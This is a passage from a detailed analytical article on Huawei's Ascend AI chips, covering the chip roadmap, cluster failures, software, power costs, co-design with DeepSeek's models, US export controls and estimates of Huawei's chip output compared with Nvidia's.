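Huawei laid out its plans in September 2025 and has mostly kept to them. The 950 chip comes in two versions. The 950PR is for processing prompts and making recommendations, and the 950DT is for training models and generating text.

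| Chip | Peak 8-bit compute | Date in the 2025 plan | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 petaflops equivalent (integers) | On sale | More than 1,000 supernodes in use by September |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 petaflop | Early 2026 | Ascend 950 supernodes in commercial use by September |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 petaflop | Late 2026 | First cluster running since November |
| Ascend 960 | 2 petaflops | Late 2027 | Ahead of schedule, with versions due in the first and third quarters of 2027 |
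| Ascend 970 | 4 petaflops | Late 2028 | In development |
| Ascend 990 | Not announced | Not in the plan | Around 2030, with LogicFolding |

Zuo and colleagues' figures imply that the 910C can do about 1.5 million billion 8-bit integer operations per second, about 50% more than the newer 950's 8-bit peak. The 950 makes up for this with more useful number formats, including a 4-bit one that doubles its speed, and with faster links of 2 terabytes per second, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Improving the connections more than the chip's raw speed is consistent with Huawei's strategy, but customers need more of the new chips to match the old 8-bit total.

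Customers can now rent the new machines through Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service, which opened in China on 30 September and to foreign customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first 950DT cluster, a joint project with other Chinese companies that cost about $150 million, also serves foreign customers.

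The largest machines are much less certain. Converge Digest reported in 2025 that Huawei would introduce the Atlas 950 SuperCluster at the end of 2026, with 64 supernodes, over 520,000 chips and 524 exaflops of 8-bit compute. A $150 million cluster is far smaller. Huawei also first promised a supernode with 15,488 chips for the Ascend 960 generation, but the version it presented in September 2026 has 4,096. That may simply be a more practical size, and few customers need 15,000 chips in one fast group.

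Nvidia already serves customers who want very large clusters. Liao and colleagues mention that leading companies have deployed training systems with 100,000 GPUs. Those systems use slower links between groups of GPUs, but by Liao's traffic figures, slower links are good enough for most of the traffic between groups. To match the compute of Huawei's planned 520,000-chip cluster, Nvidia would need about 440 Rubin racks, containing about 31,000 chips in total.

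### Failures

A bigger machine breaks more often, and Huawei's use of optics makes this worse. According to Tom's Hardware, CloudMatrix384 contains 6,912 optical modules, or 18 for each AI chip. Nvidia's rack links its 72 chips with copper. If a module lasts five years on average, one of the 6,912 fails about every six hours.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a system that would join 256 H100 chips optically, but never mass-produced it because of its cost, power use and unreliable optics, Sun writes. This shows how hard such machines are to build, and Huawei deserves credit for making CloudMatrix384 work. Nvidia's experience also suggests that it considered the same trade-off and decided that fewer chips joined by copper were better for its customers.

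The chips fail too. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, the job stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on an 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would stop about every six hours, and a job on a cluster of 520,000 chips would stop about every six minutes.

Huawei says its cloud platform can keep a training job running for 40 days and restore it within 10 minutes of a failure. If each recovery takes the full 10 minutes, the 8,192-chip machine loses a tolerable amount of time, about 3%. The 520,000-chip cluster would fail again before it had recovered, so it could run a single job only if the healthy parts kept working while the failed part restarted.

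Liao's UB-Mesh design reduces the problem by giving each rack a 65th chip, which takes over when one of the other 64 fails, and by replacing most of the optics with copper. Optics cause about 90% of the network failures in the Clos baseline. His team estimates that an 8,192-chip UB-Mesh network would go 98 hours between failures, compared with 14 for the Clos network. The estimate covers only network parts, not the AI chips themselves.

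### Software

Nvidia's customers write programs for its software platform, CUDA, which has had nearly two decades to mature. Huawei refuses to imitate CUDA and has built its own platform, CANN. Xu told Sun that Huawei's tools still lag behind Nvidia's and that many engineers are reluctant to switch.

Tests on CloudMatrix384 show that good engineers can overcome this. On one of DeepSeek's main calculations, Huawei's code used 65% of the chip's peak compute, and DeepSeek's code on the H800 used 67%. When memory was the limit, the figures were 84% and 90%. But Huawei and a partner company tuned their code by hand for one famous model. A customer with an unusual model, or without such engineers, will probably get much less from the same hardware.

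Connecting chips gets harder as their number grows. On CloudMatrix384, the bandwidth each participant achieved when sending data to experts fell by a quarter as the number of participants rose from 8 to 256. Zuo and colleagues call this a bottleneck they still have to fix. Their test used two-thirds of one machine's chips, and an Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, has 32 times as many as they tested.

Huawei made CANN open source at the end of 2025, and 陶 reports more than 3,500 active developers a month. Opening the code should help, but that is a small community for a platform that has to support every new kind of model.

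### When cheap electricity makes the trade worthwhile

China has plenty of electricity, and Patel and colleagues list its abundant power as one of the things behind Huawei's design. A worked example shows how much that matters. To match CloudMatrix384's 300 petaflops, a customer needs one and two-thirds GB200 racks, which draw 242 kilowatts. Huawei's machine draws 317 more. Over a year that comes to 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, so

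extra cost = 2.8 million kWh × price per kWh

At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $167,000 a year, or $430 for each Ascend chip, and at 3 cents it costs half that. AI processors cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, so the extra electricity is affordable even at ordinary prices. Huawei could offset five years of it by pricing its machine about $800,000 below the equivalent Nvidia racks.

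Getting the power to the chips is more expensive. A data centre without processors costs very roughly $10 million per megawatt to build, so the extra 317 kilowatts could add about $3 million for buildings, transformers and cooling. These last much longer than the chips, but the customer has to pay for them up front.

Using more power to make up for weaker chips stops making sense when the supply of power is fixed. A 100-megawatt site would provide about 54 exaflops of 16-bit compute with CloudMatrix384 machines and about 124 with GB200 racks. An American company that has waited years for a grid connection would be foolish to use it for the less efficient machine, however cheap the electricity was. The Atlas 950 would waste far more of the site's power, since it provides four to eight times less compute per kilowatt.

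The planned 520,000-chip cluster would use a significant amount of power even for China. At CloudMatrix384's power per chip, it would draw about 760 megawatts, the output of a large power station, while the equivalent Rubin racks would draw 80 to 100 megawatts.

Chinese customers often can't choose freely between Huawei and Nvidia, because US export controls restrict what Nvidia may sell them. For a company that would otherwise have no large AI computer, an inefficient one from Huawei is well worth its electricity bill. That reason to buy from Huawei would disappear if Nvidia could sell its best racks in China.

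Cheap power also can't replace HBM, Huawei's scarcest part, and machines built this way need more of it for the same compute. CloudMatrix384 uses 3.6 times as much HBM as the NVL72 for 1.7 times the compute, or about twice as much per petaflop.

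## Designing chips and AI models together

Huawei can also get more out of scarce chips by running models that need less computing. Model designers decide how much arithmetic each token takes and how much memory the model fills, while chip designers decide which kinds of arithmetic run fast. In co-design, the two groups make these choices together. According to The Star, Liao said Huawei is developing its AI chips this way, to suit models built for efficiency.

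### The pagoda and the layer cake

Liao's pagoda has 18 layers. 快科技 puts ores, sand and basic chemicals at the bottom, then manufacturing equipment, wafer processes, chip architecture, links between chips, and compilers, which translate programmers' code into a chip's instructions. AI models and applications are at the top. The article puts chip architecture on layer 4 in one place and layer 7 in another, so the numbering is only a rough guide.

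Jensen Huang divides the AI industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He can treat chips as one layer because Nvidia buys most of what is needed to produce them from other companies. Huawei can't buy what it needs this way, so Liao splits the chip layer into many. Huang also starts with electricity, which Nvidia's customers find hard to get, while Liao starts with the manufacturing supplies that Huawei struggles to get.

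Liao's rule is that the weakest layer limits the performance of the whole. Taken literally, this contradicts his other main claim, because if chip manufacturing is Huawei's weakest layer, better software and bigger clusters can't raise that limit.

The two claims fit together only if one layer can reduce what another has to supply. For a chip that runs a language model,

tokens per second ≤ the smaller of (compute / operations per token) and (memory bandwidth / bytes per token)

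A chip's compute and bandwidth depend largely on the factory, but the model's designers decide how many operations the model performs and how many bytes it moves. When compute is the limit, halving the operations per token helps as much as doubling the chip's speed. The limit that the weakest layer sets on the whole system therefore depends on the model, and co-design is an attempt to raise that limit by changing the model.

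### Slow hardware and fast software

Liao advises trying ideas in software before hardware to save money as well as time. According to 快科技, each 18-month attempt to manufacture a new chip design costs 200 to 300 million yuan, or roughly $30 to $40 million. By contrast, after DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement in 26 days on its benchmark for running models. Much of that probably came from fixing slow launch code, but nobody could have redesigned a chip in that time.

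Co-design is also difficult because models change faster than chips can be developed. According to DeepTech, fully developing a chip takes three years, so chip designers have to guess which models people will run by then. DeepSeek described V4 in June 2026 and had changed the overall structure again by September. A chip tailored closely to either version would be out of date before it shipped. Huawei is safer supporting features that many models are likely to share, such as 4-bit numbers.

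### What sparse activation saves

An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Engineers call this sparse activation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for a large recent example. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each layer has 384 experts for the router to choose from, of which it picks six, plus one that processes every token. Altogether a token uses 49 billion parameters, about 3% of the total. Each parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

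sparse model: 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations per token

dense model of the same size: 2 × 1.6 trillion = 3,200 billion operations per token

That is a 33-fold saving, leaving aside the attention step, in which the model looks back at earlier text.

Sparse activation doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the model, since the next token may use any of the experts. Even though DeepSeek stores the experts as 4-bit numbers, the model fills about 0.8 terabytes. Storing it takes about seven chips with 128 gigabytes each, and serving users takes more memory. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, which would fit on one chip in 8-bit form. But it has 284 billion in total, and the deployment guide for the serving software vLLM, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, spreads them over an Ascend server with eight chips.

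The saving in memory traffic depends on how many tokens the system processes at once. If the router spreads n tokens evenly and independently,

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 6/384)ⁿ

One token uses 1.6% of the experts in a layer, but 64 tokens together use 63%, and 256 tokens use 98%. A busy service therefore has to read nearly the whole model from memory at every step. A mixture-of-experts model does 97% less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size, but it reduces the memory traffic for reading experts by only about 2%.

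Huawei's machines have a lot of memory relative to their computing power, so sparse models suit them. But high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part Huawei finds hardest to get.

#### Savings in memory

DeepSeek has other techniques that do save memory. To avoid repeating work, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. V4 merges neighbouring entries in this cache, four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro's cache is 10% as large as its predecessor V3.2's, and each new token takes 27% as much arithmetic. The larger saving is in memory, where Huawei most needs it.

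DeepSeek went further in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model split into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains that the decoder layers can build their caches from the encoder's output, so they have to run only for the last token of a prompt. This roughly halves the work of reading a long prompt but does not reduce the work of writing the answer.

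V4.1-Flash also has lookup tables called Engram. A server can work out early which entries a layer will need, so it can keep the tables in cheaper memory and fetch entries just in time. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) studies how to schedule these fetches and cites users who have moved the tables off the AI chips. For a company short of HBM, this approach may be more useful than adding experts.

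### Liang Wenfeng and the cramped apartment

Liao gave DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng much of the credit for this approach. According to DeepTech's summary, other companies kept adding parameters and computing power, while Liang chose sparse activation, which is harder to design and train, before the limits of the easier method were obvious.

Liao compared the situation to housing, where families in a villa can waste space but those in a small apartment have to plan every corner. According to 快科技, he said that Nvidia's Blackwell has 32 times as much computing power as it strictly needs, while Ascend has only eight times. The article gives no baseline for these multiples, so they are hard to check, but their four-to-one ratio is close to the fivefold gap between the chips' peak 4-bit speeds.

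Liao said Huawei's engineers work harder on design "to trade higher complexity for less compute resource consumption". One complication is that if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and all the others wait. DeepSeek corrects this during training by adjusting the router to send fewer tokens to overloaded experts. It also trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens and introduced sparse attention later.

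The praise slightly overstates DeepSeek's originality. Google researchers, who had plenty of chips, published a large sparse mixture-of-experts model in 2017, six years before Liang founded DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own contribution was to use many small experts, make them work efficiently at a large scale, and publish how it did so. Scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek to take the idea further than its competitors did, but companies with plenty of chips use it too.

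### Which models Ascend chips have trained

Running a finished model (called serving or inference) is much easier than training one. Requests are largely independent, so a fault affects some users for a short time. In training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a small numerical error can ruin the result. In headlines about AI models, "run on Huawei" usually refers to serving.

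| Model | Work done on Ascend | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Training | 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 chips, at 30.0% utilization |
| Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | Training | Utilization 35% higher after tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Serving | 1,943 tokens generated per second per chip |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Post-training by a Huawei-led team, and serving | 1,000 chips used for the post-training |
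| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Serving | About 138 tokens per second for each stream |
| DeepSeek V5 | Training, reportedly planned for 2027 | None yet |

Huawei's own Pangu models are the best evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model from scratch. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers made training 2.4 times as fast by going from about 4,000 chips to about 6,000 and raising utilization from 18.9% to 30.0%. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into useful work on the model. The extra chips account for a factor of 1.5 and the better utilization for a factor of 1.6.

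Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 on Nvidia chips, though that model was dense and so easier to run efficiently. Pangu's training speed of 1.46 million tokens a second would also be slow for a current model. At that rate, training on the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take about 260 days.

The Pangu teams chose model architectures to suit Huawei's Ascend chips. For Pangu Ultra, they simulated many architectures on the hardware before picking one. For Pangu Pro, they sorted the experts into groups to spread the work more evenly over the chips, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that this cut the imbalance by more than half. They also added two layers that do nothing, bringing the total from 48 to 50, so that the layers would divide evenly among the pipeline stages.

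#### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on Nvidia H800 chips. In the most specific report of a failure, the Financial Times said in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend, could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Ten months later, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful at inference but struggling with training.

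Feng's article was about a partial success. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro (cited in James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model's behaviour after it has learned from trillions of tokens of general text. The team updated all the model's parameters instead of training a small add-on, so it had to get the full training system working. But post-training takes far less computing than the earlier stage, so the result doesn't show whether Ascend chips could have trained V4 from the start.

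The evidence on serving is much stronger. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash handles substantial public traffic on Ascend 950 hardware. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, and the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds. The wait was short because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input and saved the results. After the first token, each user received another about every 7 milliseconds, half the delay in the fastest CloudMatrix384 test, although that test used a different model, R1. DeepSeek's figures show that Ascend can serve users quickly, but they don't include the tokens per chip or cost needed to judge whether it does so cheaply.

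DeepSeek may next use Huawei's chips to train a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's account of the plan, based on several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls the plan a possible extension of the partnership from inference to full training, which implies that DeepSeek has not yet trained a whole model on Huawei's chips.

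快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) estimates that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 30,000 Ascend 950s, the same number it gives for Nvidia's H100. If Epoch AI is right that the Ascend has about half the H100's performance, the number is nearer 60,000. A successful V5 trained on Ascend chips would be the best evidence so far for Liao's claim that system design can make up for weaker chips. If DeepSeek returns to Nvidia for the long first stage of training, that would suggest Huawei's lag in training is due to more than inexperience.

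### Models shaped for Nvidia

The best independent argument for co-design comes from Dylan Patel, who discussed it with the investment firm Sequoia Capital in June 2026. If engineers separately double the efficiency of the chip, the software and the model, the combined gain is eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). Patel said that designing all three together can produce a 100-fold gain.

The hundredfold figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, but joint changes could beat separate ones because some changes are worth little until another layer supports them. V4's 4-bit experts save memory on any chip, but DeepSeek notes that current hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit ones. A chip designed for the mixture could be a third more efficient. Neither chip designers nor model designers could get that gain alone, but it is far smaller than a hundredfold.

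Patel's example of co-design is DeepSeek, which is awkward for Huawei. He said DeepSeek had shaped its experts for Nvidia's Hopper generation, so they run well there and badly on TPUs, Google's AI chips. He called the TPU an excellent chip that runs all of Google DeepMind's inference, but said it suits denser models. In his view, Nvidia's real protection is the fit between its hardware and the shapes of most open models, including the Chinese ones, rather than CUDA.

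If so, Liang's early choices helped Nvidia more than Huawei. R1 ran well on CloudMatrix384, but only after Huawei's engineers hand-tuned their software for a model that another company had designed.

Since then DeepSeek has begun to design for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. While developing V4, it tested a way of overlapping communication with calculation on both, and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. At first it published only the CUDA version. On 30 September 2026 it added Ascend support to six of its code libraries, including TileLang, a language that lets programmers write a calculation once and have a compiler adapt it to different chips.

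*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as a trade. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to show what its chips can do. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

快科技 goes further and says that DeepSeek's new architecture is clearly co-designed with Ascend, because it splits reading a prompt from writing an answer, the way Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips do. This is weak evidence, because companies that serve models on Nvidia hardware also separate the two stages, and DeepSeek's new code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell.

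#### Advice to chip designers

DeepSeek's V4 report includes advice for chipmakers, and some of it goes against Huawei's strategy. For each expert that processes a token, V4-Pro does 6,144 operations for every byte that has to travel between chips. As long as a chip's compute divided by its link bandwidth is below that figure, it can hide the communication behind the calculation:

bandwidth needed = 10¹⁵ operations per second / 6,144 operations per byte ≈ 163 GB/s

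An Ascend 950 needs that much bandwidth at its 8-bit peak. Its links carry 2,000 gigabytes a second, about 12 times as much. DeepSeek warns that bandwidth beyond the threshold brings diminishing returns and recommends balancing compute and links, but Huawei has put its effort into links.

Huawei can partly defend the Ascend's link capacity, because the formula covers only traffic to and from experts, and splitting a matrix between chips takes much more bandwidth. Keeping delays short also matters when a service has to answer each user quickly. Still, for the models that Liao praises most, some of that capacity may be wasted, and a future version might do better with more compute.

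### Whether American developers can use the same savings

They can, and many already do. DeepSeek publishes its models and methods, and the licence for its serving code lets anyone reuse it. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* cites a 4-bit version of V4.1-Flash that Nvidia had published by mid-October, about a month after the original. According to Patel, OpenAI's models are also sparse, more so than Anthropic's.

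More efficient models narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia only if the savings are greater on Ascend chips. If an Nvidia chip does five times the work of an Ascend, and a new model needs a tenth of the arithmetic, both chips can serve ten times as many tokens, and the Nvidia chip still serves five times as many as the Ascend.

Sparse activation may be one of them, because it reduces arithmetic and leaves memory bandwidth as the limit. A Rubin chip has about 17 times the peak 8-bit compute of an Ascend 950, but only about five and a half times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. The more a model's speed depends on memory bandwidth, the closer Nvidia's advantage gets to the smaller figure. So co-design can plausibly reduce Huawei's disadvantage by a factor of two or three on suitable work, but not remove it.

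### Whether efficient models reduce the need for chips

When DeepSeek's cheap model became famous in early 2025, investors sold AI stocks, presumably because they expected the industry to need fewer chips. The number it needs is

chips = tokens demanded per second × computing per token / computing per chip

If computing per token falls to a tenth and people use 20 times as many tokens, the industry needs twice as many chips.

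So far, demand has grown faster than the savings. Patel said the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold each year, yet computing remains scarce because better models become useful for more tasks faster than companies can add chips. DeepSeek likewise expects V4.1-Flash to make long-running agents affordable in more settings. Inputs in DeepSeek's own traffic average 98,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and few customers would have paid for requests that long at 2024 prices.

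This could change if people run out of valuable uses for cheap tokens, but nothing in 2026 suggests that will happen soon. The possibility matters less to Huawei than to Nvidia, because Huawei can't make enough AI chips for its customers. More efficient models let those customers do more with the chips they can get.

### Who keeps the profit

Liao expects profits from AI chips to shrink once a few companies dominate the market for models. DeepTech reports his view that large companies near the top of the pagoda control technical standards and orders, which lets them take profits from the chipmakers below. The three-year development cycle makes this worse, because a chipmaker has to commit money long before it knows what buyers will want.

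In 2026 the profits went instead to Nvidia and especially to the memory makers. But Huang appears to share Liao's worry. Patel said Huang supports smaller cloud companies and likes Chinese AI laboratories because he wants many customers. Huang would be in serious trouble, Patel said, if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had models that mattered. Google already designs its own chips, and Patel said Anthropic does almost all its pre-training on Google's chips.

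Co-design can give either chipmakers or AI laboratories more bargaining power. A laboratory that has designed its model for one chip loses performance if it switches to another, which strengthens the chipmaker. A very large laboratory can instead pay for a chip designed for its own models and stop buying from Nvidia. DeepSeek is not yet in either position. It needs Huawei while its access to Nvidia's chips is limited, and Huawei needs DeepSeek as a showcase for its chips, so neither can press the other very hard on price.

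Liao predicts that once memory and packaging are plentiful again, Nvidia's profit margins will fall even if its sales keep growing. This can't be tested while chips are scarce, because buyers queuing for supplies have little bargaining power. If the margins hold up with only three or four large customers left, he will have underestimated how hard it is to move a model from one chip to another.

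## Building a supply chain without American technology

Huawei can sell only as many Ascend chips as its suppliers allow it to build, however well a model suits them. The Star quotes Liao as saying that China and the United States each need "complete manufacturing and supply capabilities".

To have "complete" capabilities, China would have to make the machines that produce each part as well as the parts themselves. Chinese companies may make a part but still rely on foreign machines, which need spare parts and repairs. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI and Ahmad and Wagner to show how far each layer of the supply chain had progressed by late 2026.

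| Layer | What Chinese companies supply | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | No machines yet for advanced chips, and probably none before 2030 | DUV machines from ASML |
| Foundry | Wafers from SMIC, with Hua Hong and Huawei's own factories to follow | Many of the tools that etch, coat and inspect wafers |
| HBM | Early output from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC | Stockpiled and smuggled stacks |
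| Design software | Tools that Huawei has used for several generations of phone chips | Little that is publicly known |
| Packaging | Assembly by JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have decades of experience | Machines that align and bond wafers |

Design software is the part of the supply chain closest to full independence, because Huawei has been unable to buy the American tools. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype tool for LogicFolding, but it covers only part of what the American suppliers offer.

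### US controls since 2022

The measures of 2019 and 2020 targeted Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict exports to China as a whole, starting with advanced AI chips, the equipment to make advanced chips and the software to design them.

A year later it extended the chip rules to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. STR Trade's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* adds that exports to those places faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse a licence unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License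 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS added HBM to its export controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between those dates Samsung sent China 7 million stacks, out of a total of 13 million that China obtained. The press had reported on the coming rule for months, so buyers had plenty of time to stock up.

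Equipment controls have a similar weakness. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies because their governments have their own rules, but those governments often adopt matching controls about six months later or not at all. Chinese factories can use the gap to order years' worth of machines.

Washington has also relaxed some controls. In 2025 it greatly widened its restrictions on chip design software from Synopsys, Cadence and others, then lifted the wider restrictions within two months as part of a trade deal tied to rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. Huawei gained nothing from this because it was still on the Entity List.

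#### What Nvidia may sell to China

In January 2026 BIS changed how it judges licence applications for some advanced chips, which gave Nvidia a route to sell its H200 in China. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the weaker chip that Washington had approved before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), attaches conditions to each licence. The text in the Federal Register (2026) includes these:

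- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips, and foundries must not divert capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users with ties to China or seven other places.

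The cap could still allow a lot of computing power. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could sell 500,000 in China, equal to more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. But sales have been slow, partly because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In the first half of 2026, the full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had hit zero. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) still described a shortage of H200s that domestic chips could not fully make up.

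#### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A rule in force since 19 November restricts this. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing limits "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

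The details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

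An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. It takes 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or a little over one rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Since the companies that train leading models use tens of thousands of chips, the rule covers practically all serious work.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites if those sites share resources as one system. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers in those countries have passed chips on. There is an exception for American companies there.

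Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was meant for a data centre, and the rule also gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. BIS has good reason to care about this because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

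The November rule makes Liao's forecast more likely to come true, at least for China. A Chinese AI company that loses its rented Nvidia chips has more reason to use Ascend, even if it finds the software inconvenient.

### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so outsiders estimate it from supply-chain sources, factory capacity or the amount of memory Huawei can get, and their estimates differ. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report on the company's plans. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) ("Huawei's own HBM doubles the bus width; 960DT becomes a new base for training Chinese models") summarizes recent notes from Chinese brokerages.

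| Source | Method | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE ComSoc, relaying Bloomberg | People familiar with Huawei's plans in 2025 | About 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 model of wafers, yields and HBM | 250,000–300,000 910Cs using only Chinese HBM |
| CFi.CN | Brokerage research, November 2026 | About 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, as a target |
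| Epoch AI | Separate estimate for each source of memory | 1.5 million chips of all types |

Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful because it breaks down the total. The last column below gives each group's computing power in Nvidia H100 equivalents, counting an Ascend 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as about four-fifths.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100 equivalents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
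| Ascend 950PR | Probably CXMT, but not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

By this estimate, two-thirds of the chips use memory that could have come from China. But the chips with foreign HBM provide about 43% of the computing power, a large share for a company trying to do without foreign suppliers.

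Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR, so both numbers depend on what people close to the company have said. In its separate chip sales data, Epoch AI also gets Huawei's volumes secondhand, from other analysts, but estimates Nvidia's mainly from revenue, so the Nvidia side of any comparison is more reliable.

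#### Compared with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is 3.8% of that, or 6% using the high end of Huawei's uncertainty range and the low end of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on paper.

Without foreign HBM or the 950PR, Huawei's output would drop to 120,000 H100 equivalents, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million by 2028, when Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million. Even under optimistic assumptions about new Chinese memory factories, it expects Huawei to produce only 12 to 18 million in 2030.

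These figures measure arithmetic, where Huawei is weaker than in memory bandwidth, which matters for generating text. But if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its chips would still have only 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Which input limits output

A finished Ascend 950DT needs two compute dies, four stacks of HBM and a package that works, so

finished chips = the smallest of (good dies / 2), (HBM stacks / 4) and (good packages)

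The first two can be estimated roughly, and they are far apart.

#### SMIC's wafers and yield

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative and gave no range.

SMIC's yield is a bigger unknown, since neither it nor Huawei publishes one. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, at 137 square millimetres each. With randomly scattered flaws, that is about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. Each compute die in the Ascend 950 covers about 400 square millimetres, so

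yield = e^(−0.26 × 4) ≈ 35%

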